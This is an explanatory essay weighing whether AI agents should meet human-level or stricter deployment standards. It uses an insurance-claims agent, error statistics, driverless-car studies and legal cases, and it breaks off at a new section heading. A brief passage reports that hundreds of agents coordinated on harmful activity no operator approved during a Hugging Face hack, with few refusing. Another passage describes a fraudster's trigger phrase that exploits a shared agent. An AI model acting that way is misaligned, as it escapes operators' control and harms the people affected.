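# Should AI agents be held to human-equivalent or stricter deployment standards?

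## What a deployment standard is, and what "human-equivalent" can mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, changing records or driving a car, with little step-by-step human direction. Companies have begun to give agents work that people used to do. A deployment standard is the level of performance or safety a system must show before it goes into use. The most natural standard is to match the person who did the job before. Some writers think that is about right. Others think it is too low for a system that runs in thousands of identical copies, or too high for places where there is no person to do the job.

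Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent" and noted that even the leading AI companies stress different things. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic writes of language models that direct their own steps and tool use. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish the user, who sets the goal, from the agent, which chooses the means and acts on them. When software only recommends, a person still makes the final decision and can in theory catch a mistake, whereas an agent's mistake takes effect at once. Reed and colleagues warn, however, that the person may end up rubber-stamping the software's recommendations.

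Suppose an insurance company has an AI agent that reads claims and pays or refuses them. It gets 2% of claims wrong. The company's average clerk gets 3% wrong and its best clerk 1%, but there are too few clerks, so a third of all claims wait a month before anyone opens them. Whether the agent is good enough depends on several things besides these figures.

### How releasing an agent differs from hiring a clerk

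The damage from a bad clerk is limited to one caseload, but the damage from a bad agent is not. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025) models agents that work many jobs at once, limited mainly by computing cost. The company could therefore run every claim through one underlying model, and its competitors could buy the same one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that copies within and between firms may make the same mistakes, which then do not average out. If a new policy is badly worded, fifty clerks will misread it in several different ways and a few will ask a supervisor, whereas fifty copies of the agent will probably all misread it the same way.

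Employers and courts can also keep a human clerk in line with bonuses, fines, dismissal and the loss of a licence. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that these tools carry over badly to AI agents, which do not by default care about money, freedom or reputation. Kolt adds that such incentives would often address the wrong problem anyway. They are meant for bad motives, like those of an executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense, but an AI customer service agent that misstates company policy lacks competence.

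Licences have the same gap. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) observes that a licensed physician must still prescribe and a licensed engineer must still sign off on a bridge, even when the substance of the work came from elsewhere. Hadfield and Koh note that agents lack even the registration and identity systems that such credentials depend on, and suggest that some fields may need a digital counterpart to occupational licensing.

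Some considerations favor the agent. The firm behind it can still lose money and reputation, and agents may build up reputations of their own as records of their work accumulate. The company can also test the agent on ten thousand old claims before it handles a live one, far more than it could ask of a job applicant. But the results need careful interpretation. Reed and colleagues argue that agents are less predictable than employees, because their decisions do not follow human mental processes and their explanations may not be true. A clerk who handles ordinary claims well will probably handle an unusual one sensibly, but that inference is weaker for an agent. Because the company has fewer ways to influence an agent after release, it has to get more of its assurance beforehand.

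### The parts of a standard

A complete standard specifies what to measure, whose performance to compare it with (the benchmark), how far above or below the benchmark the system must perform (the margin), how much proof to require, and who checks the proof.

The choice of measure can decide whether an agent meets the standard before anyone picks a benchmark. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, give the example of a skin-cancer app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a useless program which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. The insurer faces a similar problem, because a claims handler can err by paying a bad claim or by refusing a good one. Suppose that in every thousand claims the agent makes 20 errors, 16 of them wrongful refusals, while the clerks make 30, of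 which 12 are wrongful refusals. The agent makes fewer errors overall but denies more people money they are owed. Deciding how many wrong payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal is a moral judgement, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting each kind of error separately so that outsiders can see how the developer made it.

The benchmark and the margin together set the acceptance threshold, the number or test that determines whether the system passes. If the company wants a third fewer errors than its average clerk makes, the threshold is 2% and the agent just passes, but if it wants half as many, the threshold is 1.5% and the agent fails. A margin can also allow worse performance than the benchmark, as in non-inferiority trials in medicine, where a new method may be slightly worse than the old one by an amount fixed in advance.

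Lawmakers can leave most of this open. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no number in the Act, nor any adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that gives one. Providers must state which measures they used and justify them. In most cases the provider also assesses its own compliance, and only certain systems, such as many medical devices, must go to an outside body. The same company may therefore choose the measure, set the threshold and decide whether its system meets it, although market surveillance authorities can step in afterwards.

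### Strict levels and strict proof

People who call for a "high standard" may want a low error rate, or they may want strong evidence for whatever error rate the developer reports. A company could promise an error rate below 0.1% after testing its agent on only fifty claims and finding no mistakes. An agent with a true error rate of 3%, thirty times the promised limit, would pass the same test more than one time in five. Another company could promise only 5% but let outsiders check ten thousand claims, which would be a looser limit with much stronger evidence behind it.

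*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) separates the two demands mathematically. One AI program drafts answers, a second scores them, and those that score high enough go out without human review. Human experts grade a sample before any answers go out. The organisation sets one limit on the error rate among released answers, and another on the chance of approving a release rule that exceeds that error rate.

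For the claims agent, the method pessimistically assumes that the true error rate is exactly at the limit, then calculates how likely a result at least as good as the observed one would be. Suppose the limit is the average clerk's 3%. If experts check 100 of the agent's claims and find two errors, that proves almost nothing, because an agent with a true error rate of 3% would make two or fewer errors about 42% of the time. If they check 1,000 claims and find 20 errors, the same proportion, the chance of doing that well falls to roughly one in thirty, and a company that accepts a 5% risk of wrong approval can deploy the agent.

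Cho and Sun also show how the work of checking grows. With the other conditions held fixed, the number of expert checks rises in proportion to

(log(1/δ) + log(1/η)) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap between the limit and the agent's true error rate, δ is the accepted chance of approving an unsafe rule, and η is the accepted chance of failing to reach the desired amount of automation although a safe rule exists. They prove that no cleverer procedure can escape this rate of growth. The logarithms make extra confidence fairly cheap: cutting both chances from 5% to 1% takes only about half as many checks again. The square makes a narrow gap expensive. If the company tightens its limit from 3% to 2.5%, the gap for an agent at 2% halves and the checks roughly quadruple. At a limit of exactly 2% no quantity of checking will reliably get the agent approved, because the method demands evidence that the true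 rate lies below the limit.

Their case study, on questions about financial reports with a 5% error limit, shows how much a lack of proof can limit the release of answers without review. As expert gradings accumulated, the share of answers that the method released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, even though the AI and the error limit stayed the same. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.20%.

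Buyers of computer security products have long made the opposite mistake of taking strict proof for a strict level. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, evaluators award assurance levels from 1 to 7. According to *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, a level 4 evaluation costs $300,000 to $750,000 and takes one to two years. The assurance level reflects how carefully the product was developed and how rigorously it was evaluated. A certificate does not mean that the product is suitable or secure, according to the slides.

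### Four humans to compare with

"As good as a human" does not specify which human, and designers of AI tests have chosen differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test in which agents work through unfamiliar interactive environments, has ten members of the public try each one and uses the upper-median performer among those who finish a level, for example the third of five. Because this excludes people who do not finish, the baseline is somewhat above the typical participant. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, has at least two experts attempt each task, after paying them for 4 to 16 hours of background reading, and keeps the best attempt. A system could therefore reach "human level" by the first definition and still be far below it by the last.

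Several human benchmarks matter for deployment. Average human performance is the easiest to measure and includes everyone's bad days. British law on driverless vehicles uses the careful and competent human driver, which excludes drivers who are tired, distracted or drunk. A standard could also be based on the best human performer, whom few customers ever get.

The available human is whoever could help at that place and time. Mollick (2023), in *The Best Available Human Standard*, proposed comparing the best AI on hand with the best person on hand, and remarked that "for many people, the Best Available Human is nobody". He still thought that the AI of 2023 could not yet do education, health care or mental health work well or safely, even though many people cannot reach experts in these fields.

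The insurer's agent passes or fails according to which of these the company picks, even with no margin either way:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to match | An agent with 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average clerk | 3% errors | Passes |
| Careful and competent clerk | The error rate of trained, rested, attentive clerks | Passes if that rate is above 2%, fails if it is below |
| Best clerk | 1% errors | Fails |
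| Available clerk | For a third of claims, a month's wait and then 3% errors | Passes |

The company has no figure for its careful and competent clerks. To get one, it would have to decide whose work to exclude, perhaps that of trainees or of anyone at the end of a double shift. Reasonable people could choose differently and arrive at 2.5% or 1.5%, which would change whether the agent meets the standard.

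If the benchmark is the available clerk, an agent that makes more errors than the clerk might still pass. Suppose 1,000 of 3,000 claims wait a month for a clerk. An agent with a 4% error rate would get 40 of those 1,000 wrong, while the clerks would eventually have got 30 wrong. Using the agent would add ten errors but spare 1,000 claimants a month's wait. Many claimants would accept that if the errors were small and easy to appeal, but few would if one of the ten made somebody lose a house. A clerk would have opened the other 2,000 claims promptly, so using the agent for those would add errors without saving the month's wait.

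### Relative and absolute standards

All four benchmarks give relative standards, which tie the agent's threshold to someone else's performance. Engineers have used such standards for other technologies. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), which compares a new system with existing or previous ones. An absolute standard sets a fixed level, such as fewer than one failure in a million, regardless of how well people perform.

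A relative standard changes when human performance changes. If the insurer retrains its clerks and their average error rate falls to 1.5%, an agent that passed last year fails this year without having changed. If the clerks grow careless, the standard for the agent drops too. Once the agent has replaced most of the clerks, nobody produces new figures to compare it with.

Another problem is that most jobs have no established error rate. Reed and colleagues note that most human activities lack agreed performance measures and that people tend to judge them by peer review. They see this as a reason to prefer a human benchmark, since a doctor can say whether a colleague would have done as well even when no one can quantify it. Peer judgment works for reviewing single decisions, but it is much harder to turn into a pass mark for a system that is about to make a million of them.

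An absolute standard avoids a changing baseline, but someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Zero is not a realistic limit. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) points out that a driverless car in open traffic can never eliminate risk, and that rules that define safety as the complete absence of risk could keep the technology off the road. Where a system does something no person did before, there is no human record on which to base the limit.

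### Four positions

There are four broad positions on how well an AI agent should perform. The first is that it should do at least as well as a human would in the same job, which would let the claims agent start work. The second is that it should do better than a human, because a single flaw repeats across every copy and can reach every customer. The third is that less than the usual human performance is acceptable where the alternative is a long wait or no service. The fourth is that the standard should depend on the task and the consequences of a mistake.

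People who disagree about these positions usually disagree about narrower questions. They differ on which human to compare an agent with, whether a better average makes up for errors that affect many people at once or do exceptional harm, and whether the fair comparison is an ideal service or the one people would actually get. Some also want an absolute limit on risk, which raises the problem of whether anyone can show before release that a system stays within it. Part of the dispute is factual, about how well agents perform compared with human workers, both typically and at their worst.

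## The case for holding agents to the same standard as human workers

In July 2026 Reed and colleagues proposed that regulators of online platforms, personal data and finance require an AI agent to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Some regulations demand a fixed result, such as an answer to every complaint within eight weeks, and an agent either delivers it or fails, just as a clerk would. Others demand reasonable care. A judge can assess a clerk's care by imagining what he or she would have done in the clerk's position, but cannot do this for a language model. Reed and colleagues would therefore still ask what a person would have done, for example whether a human claims handler with the same file would have refused the claim.

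Other claims handlers can answer that question even without an agreed measure of good work. Reed and colleagues add that society already accepts human-level performance, and that companies already bear the risk of an employee going rogue. In 1995, for example, a single trader, Nick Leeson, bankrupted Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank. A July 2026 essay, *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, also compares delegating work to an agent with delegating it to a person.

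Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, present this as a workable rule for now. Where performance is measurable, as in reading medical scans, they expect regulators to start at the human level and raise it as AI improves. They say society might accept a slightly lower standard where experts are scarce. They cite Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a precedent, although its benchmark is a careful and competent driver rather than any driver.

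Reed and colleagues' point about social acceptance is open to doubt, because people who accept human-level mistakes from humans may not accept them from machines. According to *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article from the American research institute RAND, studies have found little tolerance for mistakes made by machines. The comparison with rogue employees is also hard to reconcile with Reed and colleagues' own view that agents are less predictable than staff. An agent may mistake correlation for causation, or take risks that the company using it would never take, and the company may not notice. A company's risks stay the same only if agents go wrong about as often and as badly as employees do, and that needs to be shown for each agent.

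### Equal treatment in law

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Ryan Abbott, a law professor, argues that the same legal rules should apply to a task whether a person or an AI does it, though he does not think machines deserve rights. He worries that unequal rules lead companies to choose the worse worker. In a BRINK interview, *Should AI be Treated the Same as Humans Legally?*, he gave the example of a McDonald's cashier. The company pays payroll tax on a person but not on a machine, so it has a reason to automate even where the person is more efficient.

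Accident law can treat machines more harshly than people. If a driver hits a child who runs into the road, a court applies the negligence standard and asks whether a reasonable driver could have stopped in time. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable for injuries it causes, however careful the maker was. A driverless car counts as a product, so its maker may have to pay for a crash for which a human driver would owe nothing.

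In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) proposed holding machines to the negligence standard that applies to people. The supplier would first have to show that its machine is, on average, safer than a person. Courts would then judge each accident by what the machine did, not by how engineers designed it. The rule would cover only work that a person could have done instead, so it would apply to the driving software in a taxi but not to the engine. The manufacturer would still pay any damages, since a computer owns nothing.

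Abbott's rule covers payment for accidents, not permission to release a system, but it exposes an ambiguity in "as good as a human". Suppose half of the errors made by the insurer's agent are on simple claims that any clerk would get right. The agent's average error rate is still better, at 2% against the clerks' 3%, but in every thousand claims it makes ten mistakes that no clerk would have made. Under Abbott's rule, the insurer could keep using the agent, and the agent's supplier would pay for those ten mistakes. A regulator who took Reed and colleagues' words "in the same situation" literally would find that the agent had fallen short ten times. Supporters of parity need to say whether they mean the average or the individual case, because an agent with unusual weaknesses can meet one standard and fail the other.

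Abbott expects human performance to be only a temporary standard for machines. Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, he would have courts judge both people and machines by what a computer would have done. He finds a precedent in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case in which the court held a man of below-normal intelligence to the standard of ordinary prudence. Under Abbott's rule, a driver could do his best and still be liable for a crash that a computer would have avoided. Abbott also suggests that governments could ban human driving if driverless cars became ten or a hundred times safer.

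In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew, applied and got no refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

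The decision supports equal responsibility more than equal performance. Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, not whether the chatbot did as well as a call-centre worker would have. He treated it as part of a website, not as a kind of employee. This could matter in a harder case. An employer normally answers for an employee's carelessness at work even if it chose and trained the employee well. With a chatbot there is no careless employee, so the customer has to show that the company itself was careless, and a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. The decision also has limited weight as precedent because, as Business Law Today notes, it did not come from a court.

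### The cost of waiting for something better

When a stricter standard keeps an agent out of use, people still have to do the work, and if they make more mistakes than the agent would, the standard causes harm. Suppose an insurer requires an error rate of 1%, but its agent's rate is 2% and its clerks' rate is 3%. If the company handles 100,000 claims a year, keeping the clerks leads to 1,000 more wrong decisions each year than using the agent would. On this argument the right threshold is the human level, because a lower one would allow agents that make more mistakes than the people they replace.

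*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report on driverless cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known attempt to quantify this. They compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They used about 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how fast people would buy them. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release also saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, according to a passage from the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

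RAND illustrated the result with a pair of scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very little of the difference comes from the slightly safer cars of the early years, so early release helps mainly if it speeds up later improvement and adoption. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer drove 5% of all miles, they would save about 185 lives a year (37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10). Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of all miles would save about 26,600. Reaching that later stage one year sooner would save more lives than a century of the early cars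 at 5% of miles.

It could do so by making the cars improve faster or by getting people to adopt them sooner. Kalra and Groves emphasize improvement, arguing that driving software learns largely from experience on the road and that small test fleets gather this experience slowly. Waiting did about as well as early release only when the cars improved rapidly without wide use, which they considered implausible. In the pair of scenarios above, however, the early cars are nearly perfect only five years before the late ones go on sale, but they reach 80% of miles ten years sooner than the late ones do. Much of the gain seems to come from giving people more time to replace their old cars.

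The five hundred scenarios are also model results, not observations. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that their model does not predict how fast driverless cars will spread or improve. Users supply those assumptions, and the model calculates how many people would die. One input, the effect of driverless cars on how much people travel, can reverse the short-term result. If the cars are 10% safer per mile but lead people to travel 15% more miles in them, deaths rise by about 3.5%.

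RAND and Abbott also cite the finding that human error plays a part in more than 90% of crashes. Computers never get drunk or tired, but they make mistakes of their own, so this figure is not an estimate of how many crashes they would prevent.

Kalra's conclusion was more cautious than the headline numbers suggest. She thought driverless cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry and lead to more deaths than any delay. She also said there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) states that a driverless car would have to travel 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it is safer than a human driver. Showing that it is at least 10% safer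 would take even longer. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and said this did not influence the report.

Neither scenario has come true. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, largely because the technology was not ready. The cars first reached the public as taxis that companies owned and ran in a few cities. This was a middle course between the policies that RAND compared, because it let developers learn from real passengers long before any general sale.

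A backlash of the kind Kalra feared has also happened, though on a smaller scale. In October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because officials said the company had misled them about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, but other companies kept running theirs.

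### How far the argument carries over to office work

Early release saves less time for an agent that does office work. Drivers take decades to replace their cars, but an insurer could move all its claims to an agent within weeks. The insurer can also improve the agent before letting it pay or refuse claims, by running it on every claim in the background, comparing its decisions with the clerks', and correcting it. This works less well where an agent's actions change what happens next, as in a negotiation or a long conversation with an angry customer, because records of a clerk's work don't show how the other person would have responded to the agent. The case for learning through release is stronger for that kind of work.

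Under the substitution argument, every error also counts equally, whoever suffers it. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* cites an objection by the philosopher Patrick Lin that greater safety for one group may come at the expense of another. If driverless cars killed fewer car occupants but more cyclists, total deaths could fall and the public might still reasonably object. The insurer's agent could likewise make fewer errors overall but more on claims written in poor English. A parity standard can address this by requiring the agent to match human performance for each group as well as on average, but testing then needs enough cases from each group.

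### Judging parity without a metric

The substitution argument depends on comparing the agent's error rate with that of human workers. Where these rates haven't been measured, a company could use peer review to test the agent before release. It might give experienced claims handlers a set of decisions, half made by clerks and half by the agent, without telling them which is which, and ask them to mark the unacceptable ones.

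Such a test would catch gross incompetence, but it would be a weak check on whether the agent performs as well as the clerks. Suppose the true rate of unacceptable decisions is 10% for the clerks and 15% for the agent. A panel that read 200 decisions from each would fail to find a statistically significant difference about two times in three. The company would have to review many more decisions or accept an agent that might be noticeably worse.

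Reviewers also need to know what "the same situation" includes. The agent may read a 400-page file in a minute. A clerk would do far worse in that time but might do better with a week. For a company choosing between the agent and its staff, the sensible comparison is with a clerk who has the time and help that clerks actually get. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their standard creates uncertainty for developers and users, and the meaning of "the same situation" is one source of it.

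### Supervising an agent as if it were an employee

A clerk's 3% error rate depends partly on other people. Supervisors check files, appraisals catch bad habits, and clerks know they could lose their job or licence over a serious mistake. An agent that matches the 3% in a test has not matched the supervision and incentives behind it. Abbott and the Moffatt decision partly address this by making a company pay for an agent's mistakes, which gives the company a reason to supervise. But there is some evidence that managers may not supervise an agent as carefully as they would a person.

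Press reports in 2026 said that managers check work less carefully when their company calls an AI agent an employee. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the study behind these reports. Three of its four authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers then ran an experiment, registered in January 2026 as *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), and got usable responses from 813 of the managers.

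Each manager had 20 minutes to check up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budget documents. Some read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex. Nothing else differed between these groups, so any gap in their results had to come from the label.

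Across all 813 managers, labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no detectable difference. It did among managers whose organisation charts already included agents. Those who thought they were checking an AI employee's work scored 16% lower than those who thought they had used a tool (about 0.37 against 0.44) on a measure that rewards catching real errors and penalises false alarms. They were also more likely to ask for a further review (about 72% against 50%), even though an unnecessary request cost them money. They assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Managers who thought a human had written the drafts showed no such decline.

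*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as an 18% drop in errors found and leaves out that the effect was confined to one group. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) makes clear that the label changed little for most managers. That group was probably small. If 23% of the 813 belonged to it, it had about 190 people, or some 60 for each label. Companies also choose whether to put agents on their charts, so managers at those that do may differ from others in ways that affect the result. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the manager's own use of AI could explain the pattern and found that none did. The finding is a reason to look for the problem elsewhere, but it does not establish that managers in general neglect their agents.

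If supervisors catch a smaller share of an agent's errors than of a person's, that weakens the claim that a company's risks stay the same when an agent replaces an equally good employee. Suppose a clerk and an agent each make 30 errors in a thousand claims. If a supervisor catches 50% of the clerk's errors but only 40% of the agent's, 15 of the clerk's errors get through and 18 of the agent's do. Customers are worse off even though the agent has met the human standard. A fairer test would have real supervisors check both under ordinary time pressure, then compare the errors that remain.

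Changing the label alone may not fix this. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026) models a worker who weighs the effort of checking an AI's output against the personal benefit. In the model, some workers rationally delegate too much and check too little, even when the AI makes the task more likely to succeed and they have no psychological bias. Small differences in workers' ability to check lead to large differences in behaviour. Workers may therefore supervise an agent less because it performs well.

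Wiles told Dunham that every agent should have a human owner who is held responsible for its mistakes. Matthew Kropp, another of the study's authors, told Fortune (2026) that a person has to answer for the process because nobody can hire, fire or appraise a piece of software. Both recommendations are compatible with parity, because a company can require an agent to work as well as an employee and still hold a person responsible for its mistakes.

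### Is it a double standard to ask for more?

Some people would let an agent make as many mistakes as a person but demand a better explanation of its decisions. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) considers this an unjustified double standard. It reviews evidence that human decision-making is much less transparent than people suppose, and Zerilli and colleagues worry that regulators measure algorithms against an ideal that no person meets. People justify decisions to one another by citing their beliefs and goals, and are not expected to describe their brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give the same kind of explanation. If the insurer's agent refuses a claim, a description of the model's inner workings would not help the claimant, who should instead learn that the policy excludes flood damage and that the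 photographs show a flood.

*Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends the double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in certain kinds of situation. One area it discusses is automated transport. After a crash, "the car took the pedestrian for a plastic bag" is an everyday explanation, and a human driver might be unable to give a more detailed one. But an engineer who has to prevent the next crash needs to know whether the fault lay in a camera, the training data or last week's update, and whether every other car has it too.

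These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the claimant and the engineer need explanations for different purposes. The claimant wants to know whether the refusal was justified and how to contest it, and the kind of explanation a clerk would give is enough for that if it is true. Both agents and people may give false explanations, but the insurer can test its agent by running the same claim again with only the claimant's name or postcode changed, and checking whether the decision is different. It cannot do that with a clerk, who would remember the file. Asking for this extra evidence does not require the agent to make fewer mistakes than a clerk, and it costs the company very little.

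## The case for a stricter standard: shared errors and scale

An insurer that replaces fifty clerks with one agent may end up with fewer mistakes, but those mistakes will all come from the same system. Some people think this alone is a reason to demand more of the agent than of the clerks. Perera, chief architect of the software company WSO2, argues in *Why Does AI Have to Be Held to a Higher Bar* that AI must meet a much higher standard than people because it is faster and easier to scale up.

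People who favor a stricter standard often treat four arguments as one. Copies of an agent may make the same mistake at the same time. An agent may do so much work that even a low error rate produces many errors. Its errors may pile up before anyone notices. A person who finds a weakness in one copy can exploit it in every other copy. These problems can occur separately, and a lower error rate is not the best remedy for all of them.

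### What correlation does to the number of errors

An agent that decides 10,000 claims a month with a 1% error rate makes 100 errors in an average month. If the errors are independent, the monthly total will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If they are correlated, they come in clusters, for example when a new policy contains a clause that the agent always misreads.

For N tasks, each with error probability p, the variance of the number of errors is

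Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

where r is the correlation between the errors on any two tasks. Each task contributes p(1 − p) on its own, and each task's link with each of the N − 1 others adds r times that amount. Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, even a small correlation has a large effect when N is large. In the example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 10 if r is 0 and about 315 if r is 0.1. The average is 100 errors either way.

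Since no month can have fewer than zero errors, a spread that wide means many months with few or no errors and a few months with very many. The beta-binomial distribution, a common model of clustered errors, lets the error rate vary from month to month. Under this model, with r at 0.1, about 53% of months have no errors and about one in forty has more than 1,000.

This is worse for customers only if harm grows faster than the number of errors. If every error costs somebody $500 and has no other effect, the average cost is $50,000 a month whatever the correlation. But suppose the insurer's appeals staff can correct 200 decisions a month. If errors were independent, the staff would practically never fall behind. With r at 0.1 in the same model, errors exceed the staff's capacity in about 12% of months. So many errors fall in those months that, averaged over all months, 63 of the 100 monthly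 errors are beyond what the staff can correct.

Correlation also makes tests less informative. If the insurer tests its agent on 10,000 claims from a single month and r is 0.1, the test measures the long-run error rate about as precisely as ten independent claims would. More likely than not, the insurer would find no errors. Claims from many months, regions and policies would make a better test than a larger number from the same month.

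The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Researchers have mostly measured whether different models fail on the same question, whereas r describes one agent's errors on different tasks, so their figures cannot be used directly in the formula.

### Volume, speed and attack

At the same error rate, ten times as much work produces ten times as many errors. An office that gets 1% of 10,000 claims wrong makes 100 errors. An agent that handles 100,000 claims at that rate makes 1,000, and it would need an error rate of 0.1% to make only 100. Whether this justifies a stricter standard depends on where the extra work comes from. If the agent takes over the claims of ten such offices, the number of errors stays the same. If cheap processing encourages people to file more claims, there are more errors but also more correct payments. The case for a lower error rate is stronger when the extra work does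 not benefit the people harmed by its errors. A company that uses agents to send ten times as many debt-collection letters will send ten times as many false demands, mostly to people who owe nothing.

Volume can also make an agent's record look worse than a human's when their error rates are the same. A clerk who makes a disastrous mistake once in a million claims will probably never make one in their career. An agent with the same error rate that decides ten million claims a year will make about ten every year. The fair comparison is with all the clerks needed to decide ten million claims, who would also make about ten.

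The faster an agent works, the more damage a fault can do before anyone notices it. Suppose a clerk who decides 20 claims a day misunderstands a rule, and a supervisor finds out after 20 working days, when the clerk has decided 400 claims. An agent that decides 10,000 claims a day reaches 400 in about an hour. Perera's example is a pair of pricing algorithms on Amazon that drove the price of a biology textbook up to $23 million before a person noticed. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that faults should be found sooner. Halving the error rate would halve the damage done before discovery, while discovering the fault in an hour instead of a day would cut it by more than 95%. A rule that stopped the software above a certain price would have caught the textbook error very early.

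Deliberate attacks are different again because the attacker chooses the cases. Computer security researchers have long compared identical software to a field of identical crops, which a single pathogen can destroy. A fraudster might discover that a certain phrase in a repair invoice makes the insurer's agent approve it, then use the phrase in hundreds of claims and at every other insurer with the same agent. A clerk can be fooled too, but the next clerk may not fall for the same trick. The insurer's measured error rate would not reflect this weakness if honest customers never use the phrase. The insurer would do better to pay people to attack the agent before release and to make sure it can switch the agent off quickly.

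Similar agents can also go wrong together without any such trick. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused to take part.

### When a more accurate algorithm leads to worse decisions

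"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that this works well in normal times but fails badly after a shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can do harm even without a shock.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two general conditions, there is always some such algorithm that both firms would choose to use, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

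They explain the result with a hiring committee that has taken the first person on its list and needs one more. It could take the second person on the list, or meet again the next day and make a new list from scratch. If the same person comes top again, the new second choice is as good on average as the old one. If someone else comes top, that person is better on average than the old second choice. Making a new list therefore gives a better second hire on average, but two firms that share an algorithm always choose from the same list.

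This does not show that every shared system should meet a stricter standard. The result depends on firms competing for the same people, whereas an insurer that pays one valid claim can still pay the next. It also depends on the algorithm being only somewhat better than the human evaluators, because two firms sharing a nearly perfect one would still pick the two best candidates.

Later work suggests that the loss is limited even in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market where firms receive shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can combine many algorithms. Such a system can at least match firms that use separate algorithms by simulating those algorithms, and in the paper's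 comparisons it did slightly better. A single ordinary algorithm did worse than either. So part of the problem comes from too little independent information, and a vendor can correct that without giving each customer a different product.

### The same people rejected everywhere

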